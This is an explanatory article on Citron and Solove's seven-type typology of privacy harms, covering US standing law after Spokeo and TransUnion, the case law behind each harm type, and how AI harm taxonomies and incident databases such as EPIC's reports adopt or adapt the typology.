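# Citron and Solove's typology of privacy harms and its use in classifying AI harms

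## The concrete-injury rule and the case against it

A privacy harm is a setback that a person suffers because someone else wrongly collected, used or disclosed information about them. *Privacy Harms* (2022), by the American law professors Danielle Keats Citron and Daniel Solove, sorts these harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship. Researchers and campaigners have since used the list to label harms caused by AI systems. Citron and Solove wrote it for judges, though, because US courts dismiss many privacy lawsuits on the ground that the plaintiff hasn't shown any injury.

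Citron and Solove's article sets out which privacy harms should be cognizable, meaning that the law recognizes them as a reason to intervene. It also considers when courts should require proof of harm, and argues that they should do so far less often than they do now. These questions are separate, because a judge could accept all seven types of harm and still require proof of one in every case, or could drop the requirement in most cases and seldom need the list.

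### Who may sue, and for how much

Article III of the US Constitution restricts federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court reads as a limit on who may sue. To have standing, a plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete (real, not abstract), particular to the plaintiff, and either present or imminent. The defendant must have caused the injury, and a court must be able to remedy it. If the plaintiff lacks standing, a federal court cannot hear the case, even when the wrongdoing is clear. Article III does not bind state courts, which generally have no such requirement.

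Regulators enforce privacy statutes, but many statutes also give individuals a private right of action, which lets them sue over violations. People often cannot calculate their losses from a privacy violation, so several statutes set statutory damages, sums meant to be payable without proof of loss. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 does both. It requires companies that compile credit reports to follow reasonable procedures to keep them accurate. If a company willfully violates the Act, a consumer can recover either actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

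### Spokeo and the "close relationship" test

Read on its own, that text requires a consumer to prove only a willful violation. *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) ruled out that reading in federal court. Spokeo ran a website of personal profiles that employers used to research job applicants. Its profile of the plaintiff, Robins, wrongly described him as a wealthy, married parent with a professional job, which he said made him look overqualified and unlikely to relocate. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Robins had standing because the Act allowed suits over violations and he alleged one. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back.

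The Court reasoned that breaking a statute does not by itself cause a concrete injury. An intangible injury can be concrete, and the test is whether it has a "close relationship" to a harm that courts have traditionally accepted as a basis for a lawsuit. Congress's view is instructive but does not settle the question. A risk of real harm is sometimes enough. The Court gave a wrong zip code as an example of an error too trivial to count.

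The Ninth Circuit then reconsidered the case and found that Robins did have a concrete injury. Other courts reached inconsistent results. Citron and Solove compare two appeals rulings about employers who rejected applicants without first showing them their background reports. The Ninth Circuit found no harm because accurate information in the report would have led the employer to reject the applicant anyway. The Third Circuit let the applicants sue even though their reports were entirely accurate.

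### TransUnion: 1,853 people and 6,332 people

Five years later, in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test itself. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit-reporting agencies, sold an add-on that checked consumers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The add-on compared only first and last names. In 2011 a Nissan dealership in California ran a credit check on Sergio Ramirez, saw an alert, and refused to sell him a car.

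TransUnion had fair warning from an earlier lawsuit. A woman born in 1944 had sued over an alert that confused her with a woman born in 1971 who was on the list, and the jury wrote a note on the verdict form urging the company to overhaul its practices. TransUnion changed "match" to "potential match" and stopped flagging names that were merely similar, but it still did not compare birth dates.

Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received a similar mailing from TransUnion over about seven months. A jury found willful violations and awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million altogether. The appeals court cut the punitive damages, which reduced the total to about $40 million.

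Both sides had agreed before trial that in those seven months TransUnion had sent businesses reports on only 1,853 of these people, and that fact decided the case. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that those 1,853 could sue over the company's careless procedures. It reasoned that telling a lender that someone may be a terrorist is close enough to defamation, the old legal wrong of damaging a person's reputation by making a false statement to others. The other 6,332 could not sue, because defamation requires that somebody else receive the statement. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

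As a fallback, the 6,332 class members argued that they had been at risk, since TransUnion might have sent their files out at any time. The majority replied that a sufficiently imminent risk can justify an order to stop future conduct, but that damages require the risk to come true or to cause a separate injury, such as distress. A driver who gets home safely ahead of a reckless one has no claim for the crash that did not happen. The plaintiffs also pointed out that the agreed figure covered only 7 of the 46 months in their claim. The majority called this a serious argument but rejected it for lack of evidence, which the plaintiffs' lawyers could have sought by contacting class members.

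At the statute's rates, the 6,332 class members lost between $633,200 and $6,332,000. At the jury's figure, they lost about $6.2 million, or about $31 million of the $40 million award when the reduced punitive damages are included. No one lost more than $1,000 in statutory damages, but the ruling spared TransUnion roughly three-quarters of the award for conduct that the jury had found willful.

### Harm requirements without the Constitution

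Courts also add harm requirements when they interpret statutes. Citron and Solove give *Doe v. Chao* (2004) as the leading example. The Department of Labor had improperly disclosed the Social Security numbers of people claiming benefits for black lung disease, and the lead plaintiff described being torn "all to pieces" by it. The Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies' records, provides for a minimum payment, but the Supreme Court held that only people who first prove some actual damages can collect it. In *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper* (2012), the Court added that emotional distress does not count as actual damages under the Act. Distress is what most people suffer when an agency leaks their records, so the two rulings left few people able to collect the minimum.

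In *Senne v. Village of Palatine* (2015), the Seventh Circuit departed further from the statutory text. The village had printed drivers' personal details, including height and weight, on parking tickets and left the tickets under windshield wipers. The federal statute on drivers' records has no harm requirement, but the court still weighed the usefulness of the details against the danger they posed, and the driver lost.

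Congress can undo these rulings by amending the statutory text they interpret, but it cannot undo *TransUnion* by statute because that decision rests on Article III.

### Matching the remedy to the goal

Citron and Solove think a court should ask what a lawsuit is for before asking whether the plaintiff was harmed. Some suits seek compensation, and there the plaintiff should have to prove harm, because the harm determines the amount awarded. Others seek deterrence, to make the defendant and similar companies obey the law in future. Others seek equity, by which they mean putting things right through something other than money, such as a court order to stop. In suits for deterrence or equity, they would make harm legally irrelevant.

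Citron and Solove's case against the rule rests mostly on how privacy statutes are enforced. Regulators are short of staff. In one year people filed 47,704 complaints under the federal statute on telemarketing calls, and the Federal Communications Commission issued 23 citations. Private suits fill the gap, and statutory damages make them worth bringing. When courts also require proof of harm, the suits that the legislature was counting on fail. Many privacy injuries are small, spread over huge numbers of people, or still in the future, so a company can break the law many times without any plaintiff being able to prove a loss. Suits fail most reliably where the violation is widespread and the damage to each person is slight.

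The rule also encourages plaintiffs to plead whatever injury a court will accept. In a case about apps that took iPhone users' data without consent, the court found harm in the drain on batteries, storage and bandwidth, although the users' main complaint was that their data had been taken.

In the Fair Credit Reporting Act, Congress also restricted consumers' state-law claims against credit agencies for defamation and invasion of privacy, and gave consumers a federal right to sue in exchange. After *TransUnion*, people like the 6,332 class members cannot use that right in federal court, even though their state-law claims remain restricted.

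Citron and Solove grant that many class actions amount to a shakedown, in which companies pay the lawyers to go away, and that a trivial sum multiplied by a billion users could put a firm out of business. They propose setting damages at whatever level deters best, and they suggest that legislatures could let courts dismiss a suit where a regulator has already done enough. But they offer no formula for the right level, so a judge who adopted their scheme would have to find the number some other way. A fixed statutory sum per person would multiply across users just as compensation does.

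### The majority's reasons

The *TransUnion* majority did not dispute that private suits are useful, but it said that a useful arrangement is still invalid if the Constitution forbids it. It gave two reasons for thinking that the Constitution forbids this one.

The first argument for the concrete-injury rule comes from Article III. Suppose a factory in Maine pollutes a neighbor's land, and a woman in Hawaii who has lost nothing sues the factory under the same environmental law as the neighbor. If Congress could give her a right to damages, it could let almost anyone sue over any breach of federal law, and courts would end up supervising legal compliance in general.

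The second argument for the rule comes from Article II, which gives executive power to the president. Deciding which violators to pursue, and how hard, is the executive's job. Private plaintiffs and their lawyers answer to no voters and have no duty to consider the public interest. WLF's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a note from a legal group that had filed a brief in the case, defended the ruling on this ground, arguing that the lower court had handed enforcement of federal law to plaintiffs' lawyers.

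Justice Thomas dissented, joined by the Court's three liberals. In his account, the founders' generation let people sue over a violation of their private rights, such as a trespass on their land, without showing damage, but required them to show damage when they sued over a breach of a duty owed to the community. Rights created by statute were treated like other private rights. The first Congress let copyright holders collect damages without showing any monetary loss, and in 1813 Justice Story rejected a patent infringer's argument that nobody had suffered actual damage. The Court first used the phrase "injury in fact" in 1970. The duties in the Fair Credit Reporting Act are owed to the particular consumer whose file it is, so Thomas considered their breach a sufficient injury.

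Justice Kagan's separate dissent was more cautious. She kept the concrete-injury requirement but would have courts defer to Congress unless it could not reasonably have thought that a suit would help to compensate or prevent the harm. She was also scathing about the majority's view of the facts, including its refusal to assume that the 8,185 class members had opened the envelopes containing the credit files they had all requested.

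### How far the reply goes

Solove and Citron (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, adopt Thomas's history and also criticize the test itself. They ask how close a "close relationship" must be, and to the common law of which century. The majority listed intrusion upon seclusion, roughly prying into someone's private life, among its traditional harms, yet courts did not widely recognize it until the mid-twentieth century. Intrusion also requires no disclosure to anyone, so they ask why the 6,332 class members needed to show disclosure. They argue that a false terrorist flag does damage before any lender sees it, because a person who knows about it will put off applying for loans and jobs. This last argument is sound in general, but it is less helpful to the 6,332 because the trial record did not show which of them knew about the flag.

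The reply is a good one on Article III, because a credit file concerns one identifiable person and none of the 6,332 class members is in the position of the woman in Hawaii. The majority explained why "injury in fact" appeared so late by saying that Congress had rarely authorized suits by unharmed people before the twentieth century. That may account for suits by bystanders, but it doesn't explain Story's patent case.

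The majority, however, gave a harder example, in which Congress gives every American an individual right to clean air and $100 from any business that breaks any pollution law anywhere. Under Thomas's test, that looks like a private right, so Congress could turn any public duty into a private one by careful drafting. Thomas does not answer the example, and neither do Solove and Citron.

Citron and Solove's essay also doesn't address the Article II argument, and their case for deterrence makes that argument harder to answer. Thomas would let a plaintiff sue to vindicate her own right, but they defend a "private attorney general" who enforces the law for everybody and collects a bounty, which is very nearly how the majority describes the problem. They even defend a woman who bought 35 cell phones to catch illegal telemarketers and sue them. The appeals ruling they quote in support of bounties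 requires the suit to redress an injury to somebody, though not necessarily to the bounty hunter.

A better answer could draw on Thomas and Kagan. Thomas notes in passing that the first Congress passed six statutes letting private informers sue over conduct that injured the public and share the proceeds with the government, which weighs against the view that the founders reserved enforcement to the executive. Kagan's test also allows for deterrence, because it counts preventing harm as well as compensating for it. Citron and Solove have a strong policy argument and a strong constitutional argument for people like the 6,332, but they have not shown that Congress may make harm irrelevant wherever deterrence is the aim.

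### The rule since 2021

The Supreme Court has not changed the concrete-injury test. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (January 2026), the Court let a congressman challenge the counting of late-arriving ballots without showing that they might cost him the election. It cited *TransUnion* for the point that reputational harms are classic injuries. In *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (August 31, 2026), the Court allowed work on a White House ballroom to continue during the litigation. The preservation group relied on one member who expected to find the building distasteful. The Court quoted the *TransUnion* formula and said that distaste is not a concrete injury.

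Lower courts cite the ruling often, with more than 5,000 federal citations according to Caldwell and Batalden's *Revisiting TransUnion's Underused Standing Rule, 5 Years On* (2026). Parts of the rule remain unsettled. The justices declined to decide at what stage members of a class must show standing, according to Mealey's *U.S. High Court Won't Decide Nissan's Question Regarding Class Members' Standing* (2025). A data-breach case that might have produced a Supreme Court ruling settled instead, according to Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026). The settlement left in place an appeals ruling that two people whose driver's license numbers had appeared on the dark web could seek damages.

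Courts have already applied the rule in suits over AI systems, with some odd results. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), people in Illinois sued Clearview, which had built a face-recognition database from photographs it gathered online. They sued in state court under the state's biometric privacy statute, on behalf of a class that they said had suffered no injury beyond the violation of the statute. Clearview moved the case to federal court, where the plaintiffs argued that they themselves lacked standing. The Seventh Circuit, applying *Spokeo*, agreed and let the case return to state court. The plaintiffs wanted this outcome because the Illinois Supreme Court had already held that the statute requires no proof of harm.

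In *Raw Story Media v. OpenAI* (2024), news outlets alleged that OpenAI had removed authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before training ChatGPT on them, violating a federal copyright statute that provides for statutory damages. A federal judge in New York applied *TransUnion* and dismissed the suit because the outlets had not shown that the removal alone had injured them. In 2021, Solove and Citron had doubted that the Supreme Court would ever curtail copyright suits for lack of harm, because doing so would shock the media industry. *Raw Story* went against media companies on that ground, although it came from a trial court and concerned copyright notices rather than copying itself.

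## The seven types of privacy harm

Citron and Solove think that courts requiring a concrete injury have no account of what counts as one in privacy cases. They offer their seven types of harm to provide that account.

### Problems and harms

The typology depends on a distinction between problems, which are undesirable states of affairs, and harms, which are setbacks to somebody's interests. Citron and Solove take their test for harm from the philosopher Joel Feinberg: an interest is set back if it is in worse condition than it would have been without the invasion. A company that leaves its customer files unprotected has created a problem, but courts disagree about whether it has also harmed the customers.

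Solove had already made a list of the problems. In 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser had sorted privacy cases into four torts (civil wrongs for which the victim can sue). But most privacy law now lies outside tort, in the Constitution, the rules of evidence and hundreds of statutes. Solove (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, therefore proposed a longer list, which a law review published in 2006. This 2006 taxonomy has 16 activities in four groups, which Time's *What Is ‘Privacy’* reproduced:

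| Group | Activities |
|---|---|
| Information collection | interrogation, surveillance |
| Information processing | aggregation, exclusion, identification, insecurity, secondary use |
| Information dissemination | appropriation, blackmail, breach of confidentiality, disclosure, distortion, exposure, increased accessibility |
| Invasion | decisional interference, intrusion |

Most of these are things that somebody does with information or to a person. The 2022 typology lists the resulting harms to the victim, so any entry on one list can correspond to several on the other. A teaching chart from Seton Hall's law school, also titled *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, illustrates disclosure with an agency that reveals a person's address to a stalker, who then commits murder. The same disclosure might have led only to months of fear, or to the cost of moving house. Conversely, a single harm, such as losing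 a job, can result from disclosure, distortion or surveillance.

Citron and Solove are slightly inconsistent about how their lists of privacy problems and privacy harms relate. In one footnote they call harms a subset of problems, and in another they describe problems as creating harms. The second description is more useful because it lets a judge consider the defendant's conduct separately from its effect on the plaintiff.

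### Why courts miss privacy harms

Privacy harms are often small and come from many sources. One unwanted email is a nuisance, but hundreds are a burden, even though no single sender is responsible for much of it. A company can also do a little damage to each of several million people. Nobody will sue alone over such a small harm, and judges are reluctant to find any harm because a class action could ruin the company.

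Timing is another problem. If one company wrongly passes data to another, the damage depends on what the recipient does with it. The recipient may never use it, or may use it only after the deadline for suing has passed. After a data breach, people at least know roughly what to fear, mostly fraud and identity theft. Other violations can lead to a much wider range of injuries, so it may be unclear both whether harm will come and what it will be.

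Privacy violations also harm society. Citron and Solove cite scholars who think that democracy, culture and civility depend on privacy, but courts usually consider only the harm to the plaintiffs. The typology has no separate type for harm to society. It covers this harm under other types, for example when fear of monitoring narrows public debate.

For most of the types, Citron and Solove look for a similar harm that courts already accept in another field and argue that the privacy harm deserves the same treatment, though the parallels vary a good deal in quality. This approach suits judges, who reason from precedent, and fits the "close relationship" test of *Spokeo* and *TransUnion*. It also ties the typology to American law, as *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) points out.

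### Physical, economic and reputational harms

Physical harms are bodily injury and death. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), Liam Youens paid Docusearch, a data broker, to find out where Amy Boyer worked. Docusearch hired someone to phone Boyer and trick her into revealing the address. Youens went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a broker or private investigator must take reasonable care not to expose the person it investigates to unreasonable risk, because stalkers are known to use such services.

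Citron and Solove trace the reasoning to a 1970 ruling against a landlord who had left an apartment building unguarded after repeated attacks on tenants. They think it should also apply to online platforms, but section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Courts are also less receptive when nobody has been hurt yet. They seldom see harm in the publication of a home address, even when the publisher wants to expose the person to harassment or attack, a practice known as doxing.

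Economic harms are losses of money or value, and courts accept even very small ones. In *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), cardholders sued the company for profiling them by their spending habits and using the profiles for marketing. An Illinois appeals court held that the company had created the value of its lists by sorting and combining the names, and had taken no value from any cardholder. That holding is hard to dispute under Feinberg's test, because American Express had gained but the cardholders were no poorer. Their better complaint was that the company had used their records in a way they had not agreed to, which is an autonomy harm.

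Citron and Solove could not find a privacy case that counted victims' time spent dealing with a violation as a harm. They compare this lost time to loss of consortium, for which courts compensate people who lose a spouse's companionship and support. The comparison is weak, because losing a spouse's companionship is very different from spending an afternoon on the phone with a bank.

Reputational harms are injuries to a person's standing in the community. Courts have recognized them for centuries, and defamation law presumes damage for some accusations, such as having a sexually transmitted disease. In *Perkins v. LinkedIn* (2014), a court extended the idea to users whose contacts had received repeated invitations from LinkedIn in the users' names, which might have made them look like pests. Courts are less likely to recognize harm from errors that nobody has acted on. In *Sarver v. Experian*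 (2004), a man whose credit report wrongly recorded a bankruptcy could not show damages because he had not yet applied for credit. Citron and Solove ask whether he should have had to apply for a loan just to produce evidence. They compare a corrupted file to a house that a guest has left filthy, because the owner has suffered a loss even though the house would sell for the same price.

### Psychological harms

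Psychological harms have two subtypes. Emotional distress covers painful or unpleasant feelings, such as fear, embarrassment and anger. Disturbance covers interruptions to peace and quiet.

Courts treat distress differently depending on the claim. Distress alone is enough in cases under Prosser's four privacy torts, and judges rarely discuss the point. They are wary of it elsewhere. The Supreme Court, for example, excluded distress from the Privacy Act's "actual damages". Contract law generally excludes it too, except in personal contracts such as those for wedding dresses or cosmetic surgery. Citron and Solove see no good reason for the difference and suspect that many judges are unfamiliar with the privacy torts.

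The main disputes over disturbance have arisen under the federal telemarketing statute. In *Salcedo v. Hanna* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that one unwanted text message was too slight to be a concrete injury. The Seventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Gadelhak v. AT&T* (2020), in an opinion by Amy Coney Barrett, who later joined the Supreme Court. She reasoned that the buzz of an unwanted text intrudes on private peace and quiet in the same way as the ring of an unwanted call.

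Citron and Solove report this as an open split, but it closed the year after their article appeared, when the full Eleventh Circuit unanimously abandoned *Salcedo* in *Drazen v. Pinto* (2023). The case concerned a $35 million settlement between the web-hosting company GoDaddy and about 1.26 million people, some 91,000 of whom had received a single text. GoDaddy argued that the nearest traditional wrong, intrusion upon seclusion, requires conduct that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The court replied that the new harm must resemble the old one in kind but may be smaller in degree. GoDaddy had conceded that one text a day for thirty days would be enough, so the parties disagreed only about how many texts were needed, which Congress may decide.

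This reasoning helps when a small harm resembles an older legal wrong, but not when the harm lacks an essential element of that wrong. A year earlier, the same court had rejected a suit by a man whose debt collector had passed his details to a mailing company, because the tort he relied on requires disclosure to the public at large. Several of the autonomy harms also lack an essential element of the older wrongs they resemble.

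### Autonomy harms

Autonomy harms restrict, undermine or improperly influence people's choices. Victims may lose the freedom to decide, or wrongly believe that they are deciding freely. Autonomy harms have six subtypes, more than all the other types combined.

**Coercion** is undue pressure on someone's freedom to act or choose. For example, a federal health statute forbids requiring patients to hand over data for marketing as a condition of treatment. Citron and Solove found few cases involving coercion, but they expect courts would readily accept it as a harm because it is so blatant.

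**Manipulation** is undue influence over someone's behavior or decisions. Citron and Solove draw on Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who observe that people almost always know when someone is coercing them but may never find out that they were manipulated. Shaun Spencer, whom they also cite, defines manipulation as deliberately exploiting a bias or vulnerability to influence behavior. Few privacy plaintiffs have sued over it. Spencer doubts that many could win, because people respond so differently that a plaintiff can hardly prove what the manipulation caused. Citron and Solove concede that the line between manipulation and ordinary persuasion is contestable and do not draw it.

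**Failure to inform** means withholding information that people need to make choices about their data or to use their rights. In *Long v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2018), mentioned earlier, the Third Circuit let job applicants sue although their background reports were accurate. Three men with old drug convictions had applied for jobs operating vehicles, and the agency turned them down after checking their records. The Fair Credit Reporting Act required the agency to send each man a copy of his report and a description of his rights before rejecting him, but it sent neither.

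The court let the men sue over the missing reports, since someone who sees a report in time can correct it or explain why an old conviction should not matter. It found no injury from the missing notices. The men argued that people who are never told their rights may let their claims lapse, but the court answered that these three had learned of their rights and sued within the deadline, "so they were not injured." The three also could not rely on class members who might still be unaware of their rights, because named plaintiffs must show an injury of their own.

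Citron and Solove call this a closed circle, because people who do not know their rights will not sue, and anyone who does sue evidently knew enough. The statute's deadline makes the problem worse. A consumer must sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of the violation itself, so an applicant who finds out after six years is too late to sue, despite having suffered exactly the injury that the men described.

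Citron and Solove go slightly too far when they conclude that plaintiffs will never be able to enforce the notice requirement. The Third Circuit contrasted the three men with a plaintiff in another case, who could sue over a badly presented disclosure because he said he had misunderstood it and signed a waiver he would otherwise have refused. By that reasoning, an applicant might still have standing if they learned of the right late, but within the deadline, and lost something in the meantime.

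**Thwarted expectations** arise when an organization undermines choices people have made, typically by breaking a promise about their data. Courts mostly dismiss these claims unless some other harm comes with them. In *Smith v. Chase Manhattan Bank* (2002), the bank had sold customers' data in breach of its own privacy policy. A New York court found no actual harm because the customers had only received offers they could decline. The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, regularly acts against companies that break such promises, on the ground that they deceived consumers.

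Citron and Solove draw a parallel with building contracts, where courts sometimes enforce a customer's taste even if it adds nothing to the property's value. In one New York case, a contractor's unfinished work lowered the value of some land by $3,000, and the court awarded $90,000. They also quote their most famous authority, Judge Cardozo in *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), who wrote that a builder has no general license to install whatever he thinks is "just as good". The case helps them less than the quotation suggests, because Cardozo ruled for the builder and limited the owner to the difference in value, which was next to nothing. The parallel is also imperfect because a building can be finished or rebuilt at a known cost, and there is no such figure for data that a bank has already sold.

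James Cooper and Joshua Wright think this subtype is far too broad. They imagine a smart-oven app that records how people use the oven and improperly shares the records. In their view, a surprising use of data is not always a privacy harm, and the market or the legal system may deal with the surprise. Citron and Solove reply that the market cannot work if customers misunderstand what an app does and cannot weigh its risks.

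That reply explains well why customers in the market cannot protect themselves, but it leaves most of the objection unanswered. Cooper and Wright asked whether every surprised customer is worse off. Someone whose baking times reached an advertiser, with no further consequences, has lost a choice and perhaps nothing else. If losing a choice is enough to count as harm, the category is as wide as Cooper and Wright say. Citron and Solove could accept that, since they say privacy harms vary in severity, but they give no threshold below which a thwarted expectation is no longer a harm.

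**Lack of control** is the inability to make certain choices about one's data or to stop certain uses of it. It differs from a thwarted expectation because the right to control the data usually comes from a statute, which the victim may never have heard of. In *Braitberg v. Charter Communications* (2016), a cable company kept customer data that the law required it to delete. The Eighth Circuit held that keeping the data did not by itself create a material risk of harm. Other courts have accepted loss of control as an injury.

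Citron and Solove cite *Prince Albert v. Strange*, an English case from the 1840s, as precedent here. The court stopped William Strange from publishing a catalog that described etchings the royal couple had made of their family. The pictures were not embarrassing, and the couple had already shown them to people they loved, so the harm they faced was losing control over who else would know of them. The precedent is stronger for people whose data a company is about to pass on than for Charter's customers, whose data stayed where it was.

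**Chilling effects** occur when people hold back from lawful activities such as speaking, worshipping or joining a group. After news broke that the gay dating app Grindr had shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, some users told reporters that they would no longer disclose their status on any dating app. The Supreme Court limited such claims in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) by holding that a "subjective chill" is no substitute for a specific objective harm, present or threatened. Lower courts have since struggled to separate subjective chills from objective ones.

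### Discrimination and relationship harms

Discrimination harms entrench inequality and disadvantage people because of their sex, race, age or other characteristics. Suppose a hiring service scores candidates partly on data about painful periods or infertility. A rejected applicant has lost an opportunity, but Citron and Solove also count the stigma of unequal treatment and the effect on women as a group. She will probably never learn why she was rejected. Tort law has no concept for this harm. Some federal statutes recognize it, including one that bars employers from requesting genetic information. Civil rights law has the terms to describe it, but courts have rarely applied them to privacy violations.

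It is debatable whether this is a privacy harm. Angel and Calo (2024) argue in *Distinguishing Privacy Law* that Solove's 2006 approach replaced a definition of privacy with a social test, under which a problem counts as a privacy problem if courts, officials and established scholars call it one. They say the field then absorbed algorithmic bias and consumer manipulation, with no clear reason why those belong and fake news does not. Solove (2026) replies that privacy is several different things that share family resemblances.

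This dispute also affects the typology. None of its seven types is unique to privacy, since people can lose money, sleep or friends for unrelated reasons. A harm is a privacy harm when a privacy violation caused it, and recognizing a violation requires the 2006 taxonomy or something like it.

Relationship harms damage relationships that matter to people's health, well-being and daily lives. The immediate loss is confidentiality, and the trust that sustains the relationship may also erode over time. Courts generally will not force a therapist or priest to reveal what a patient or penitent said, and they let patients and bank customers sue over breaches of confidence. They mostly do not extend this right to sue to friends and relatives, or to people whose data a company holds. Citron and Solove point to the law of trusts, which requires a trustee to act loyally and carefully for the beneficiary,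 and they cite scholars who would impose similar duties on companies that collect personal data. Courts have moved slowly in that direction.

### From fourteen categories to seven

An earlier draft of the typology had fourteen categories on a single level, according to a review in Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship. Solove wrote on his blog that several readers had found the scheme unwieldy, with too many categories that seemed to overlap. He and Citron therefore moved six of the categories under two broader headings, psychological harms and autonomy harms.

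The regrouped list is easier to remember, but it still has thirteen categories (five undivided types and eight subtypes), only one fewer than before. "Vulnerability" and "data quality" no longer have headings, and the discussion of inaccurate records moved to reputational harm. Coercion and manipulation were each given a heading.

Much of the overlap between types therefore remains. Citron and Solove describe doxing as a combination of physical risk and fear. They explain lack of control, an autonomy harm, partly as an injury to "peace of mind", which they also say disturbance disrupts. When harassers post a woman's nude photographs, Citron and Solove count reputational and emotional harm, and treat discrimination as an additional dimension of the same injury. The overlap need not matter to a judge deciding on standing, because one accepted injury is enough for a claim to go ahead, but it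 is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to count harms by type.

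## How AI harm taxonomies and incident databases use the seven types

Several organizations keep public lists of AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm, and label them using a harm taxonomy, a set of defined categories. Some of these taxonomies include physical, psychological, reputational and autonomy harms, as Citron and Solove's typology does, but this overlap does not prove that they derive from it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, took its categories from Citron and Solove's article. Lee and colleagues, who studied 321 AI privacy cases, instead used Solove's 2006 taxonomy of privacy problems. The taxonomies of two other groups, AIAAIC and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), do not cite the article, so it is unclear whether they drew on it.

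The 2006 taxonomy lists privacy problems and the 2022 typology lists harms, so a database that switched from one to the other would count different things. The two lists are easy to confuse. *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (2024), for example, which proposes a framework for chatbots, treats the seven types as an expanded version of the 2006 taxonomy.

### EPIC's nine harms

EPIC adopted the typology in *Generating Harms* (May 2023), a report on generative AI that it later attached to its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024). The report bases its categories on Citron and Solove's typology and a taxonomy that the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini promotes. That taxonomy has three headings: loss of opportunity, economic loss and social stigmatization. An appendix merges the two into nine harms, the seven types plus loss of opportunity and "social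 stigmatization and dignitary harms". Economic loss has no separate entry, presumably because economic harm already covers it.

Loss of opportunity covers people whom an AI system keeps from getting a job, a home, an education or government benefits. Under the seven types, such a person could be classified as a victim of economic harm or discrimination, but both labels require more information. A rejected applicant might not have been hired anyway, and she may never learn whether her sex or race counted against her. The dignitary category includes loss of liberty and the reinforcement of stereotypes, so a wrongful arrest fits there more clearly than under any of the seven types, the nearest of which is probably autonomy. Both additions also increase the overlap between categories, and EPIC describes loss of opportunity as related to four of the original seven.

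EPIC's definitions mostly follow the article, but EPIC mistakenly calls psychological harms such as anxiety and irritation "legally cognizable". Citron and Solove wrote the article partly because courts so often refuse to recognize such harms. *First, Do No Harm* (2023), a paper on AI product liability, uses the same nine definitions.

EPIC also drops the typology's link to privacy violations and applies the labels to any harm from generative AI. Its chapter on market concentration, for example, lists competitors' difficulty in developing their own systems as an autonomy harm. The labels are easy to apply to such harms, but the legal parallels that Citron and Solove drew for most of the types do not carry over.

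A sequel, Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues' *Generating Harms* (2024), largely kept the scheme but found that some harms fell outside it. For elections, it added a "societal" label, which the seven types lack, to cover the loss of trust in government and voting. In June 2024, EPIC also urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes federal guidance on managing AI risk, to base its own work on both taxonomies. The agency's draft listed twelve risks of generative AI, and EPIC wanted it to sort them by whom they harm and how.

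EPIC's *Tracking of Real Algorithmic Harms in California as Enforcement Continues* (2025) is the most direct test of the labels. It is a table of 18 examples that EPIC considers relevant to enforcing California's consumer privacy statute. It names both source taxonomies but uses only some of their labels. Autonomy appears in 14 of the examples, psychological harm in nine, economic harm in seven, discrimination in six and physical harm in four. Reputational and relationship harms do not appear.

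EPIC's table applies the autonomy label to 14 of its 18 examples, so the label does little to distinguish them. It covers both teachers who grade homework with AI and police who share drivers' locations with states that restrict abortion. Citron and Solove's six subtypes of autonomy harm would have separated these cases, but EPIC names a subtype only once, when it records chilling effects from school web filters.

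EPIC's omission of relationship harm is more surprising. It labels one example, chatbots that replace school counselors and may reduce students' chances to connect with people, as harm to autonomy and to public education. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (2026), a study of digital privacy incidents, also has no relationship category.

EPIC does not use Buolamwini's distinctive terms either. In one example, a job applicant alleges that software from the company Workday screened him out because of his race, age and disability. This is a clear case of loss of opportunity, but EPIC gives it five other labels for harm to individuals, including "political & community participation", which comes from neither taxonomy. Thirteen of the 18 examples also carry a societal label, most often "equality". By 2025, EPIC was using five of the seven types for harms to individuals and its own terms for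 harms to society.

### Coding problems instead of harms

In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked how AI changes privacy risks. They used Solove's 2006 taxonomy as a baseline because it predates modern AI. They mention Citron and Solove's later work on harms only in their review of earlier research.

The cases came from the repository of AIAAIC, a group that has collected reports of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents. In August 2023 it held 1,049 cases, of which 364 had a privacy label. Two researchers read all 364 and kept 310, discarding those that involved no AI or no privacy risk to users. They also read 69 of the 685 cases without the label and found 11 more that belonged, for a total of 321. At that rate, the 616 cases they did not read would include roughly a hundred more privacy cases. Since the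 11 raised no new kind of risk, these omissions affect the totals more than the list of categories.

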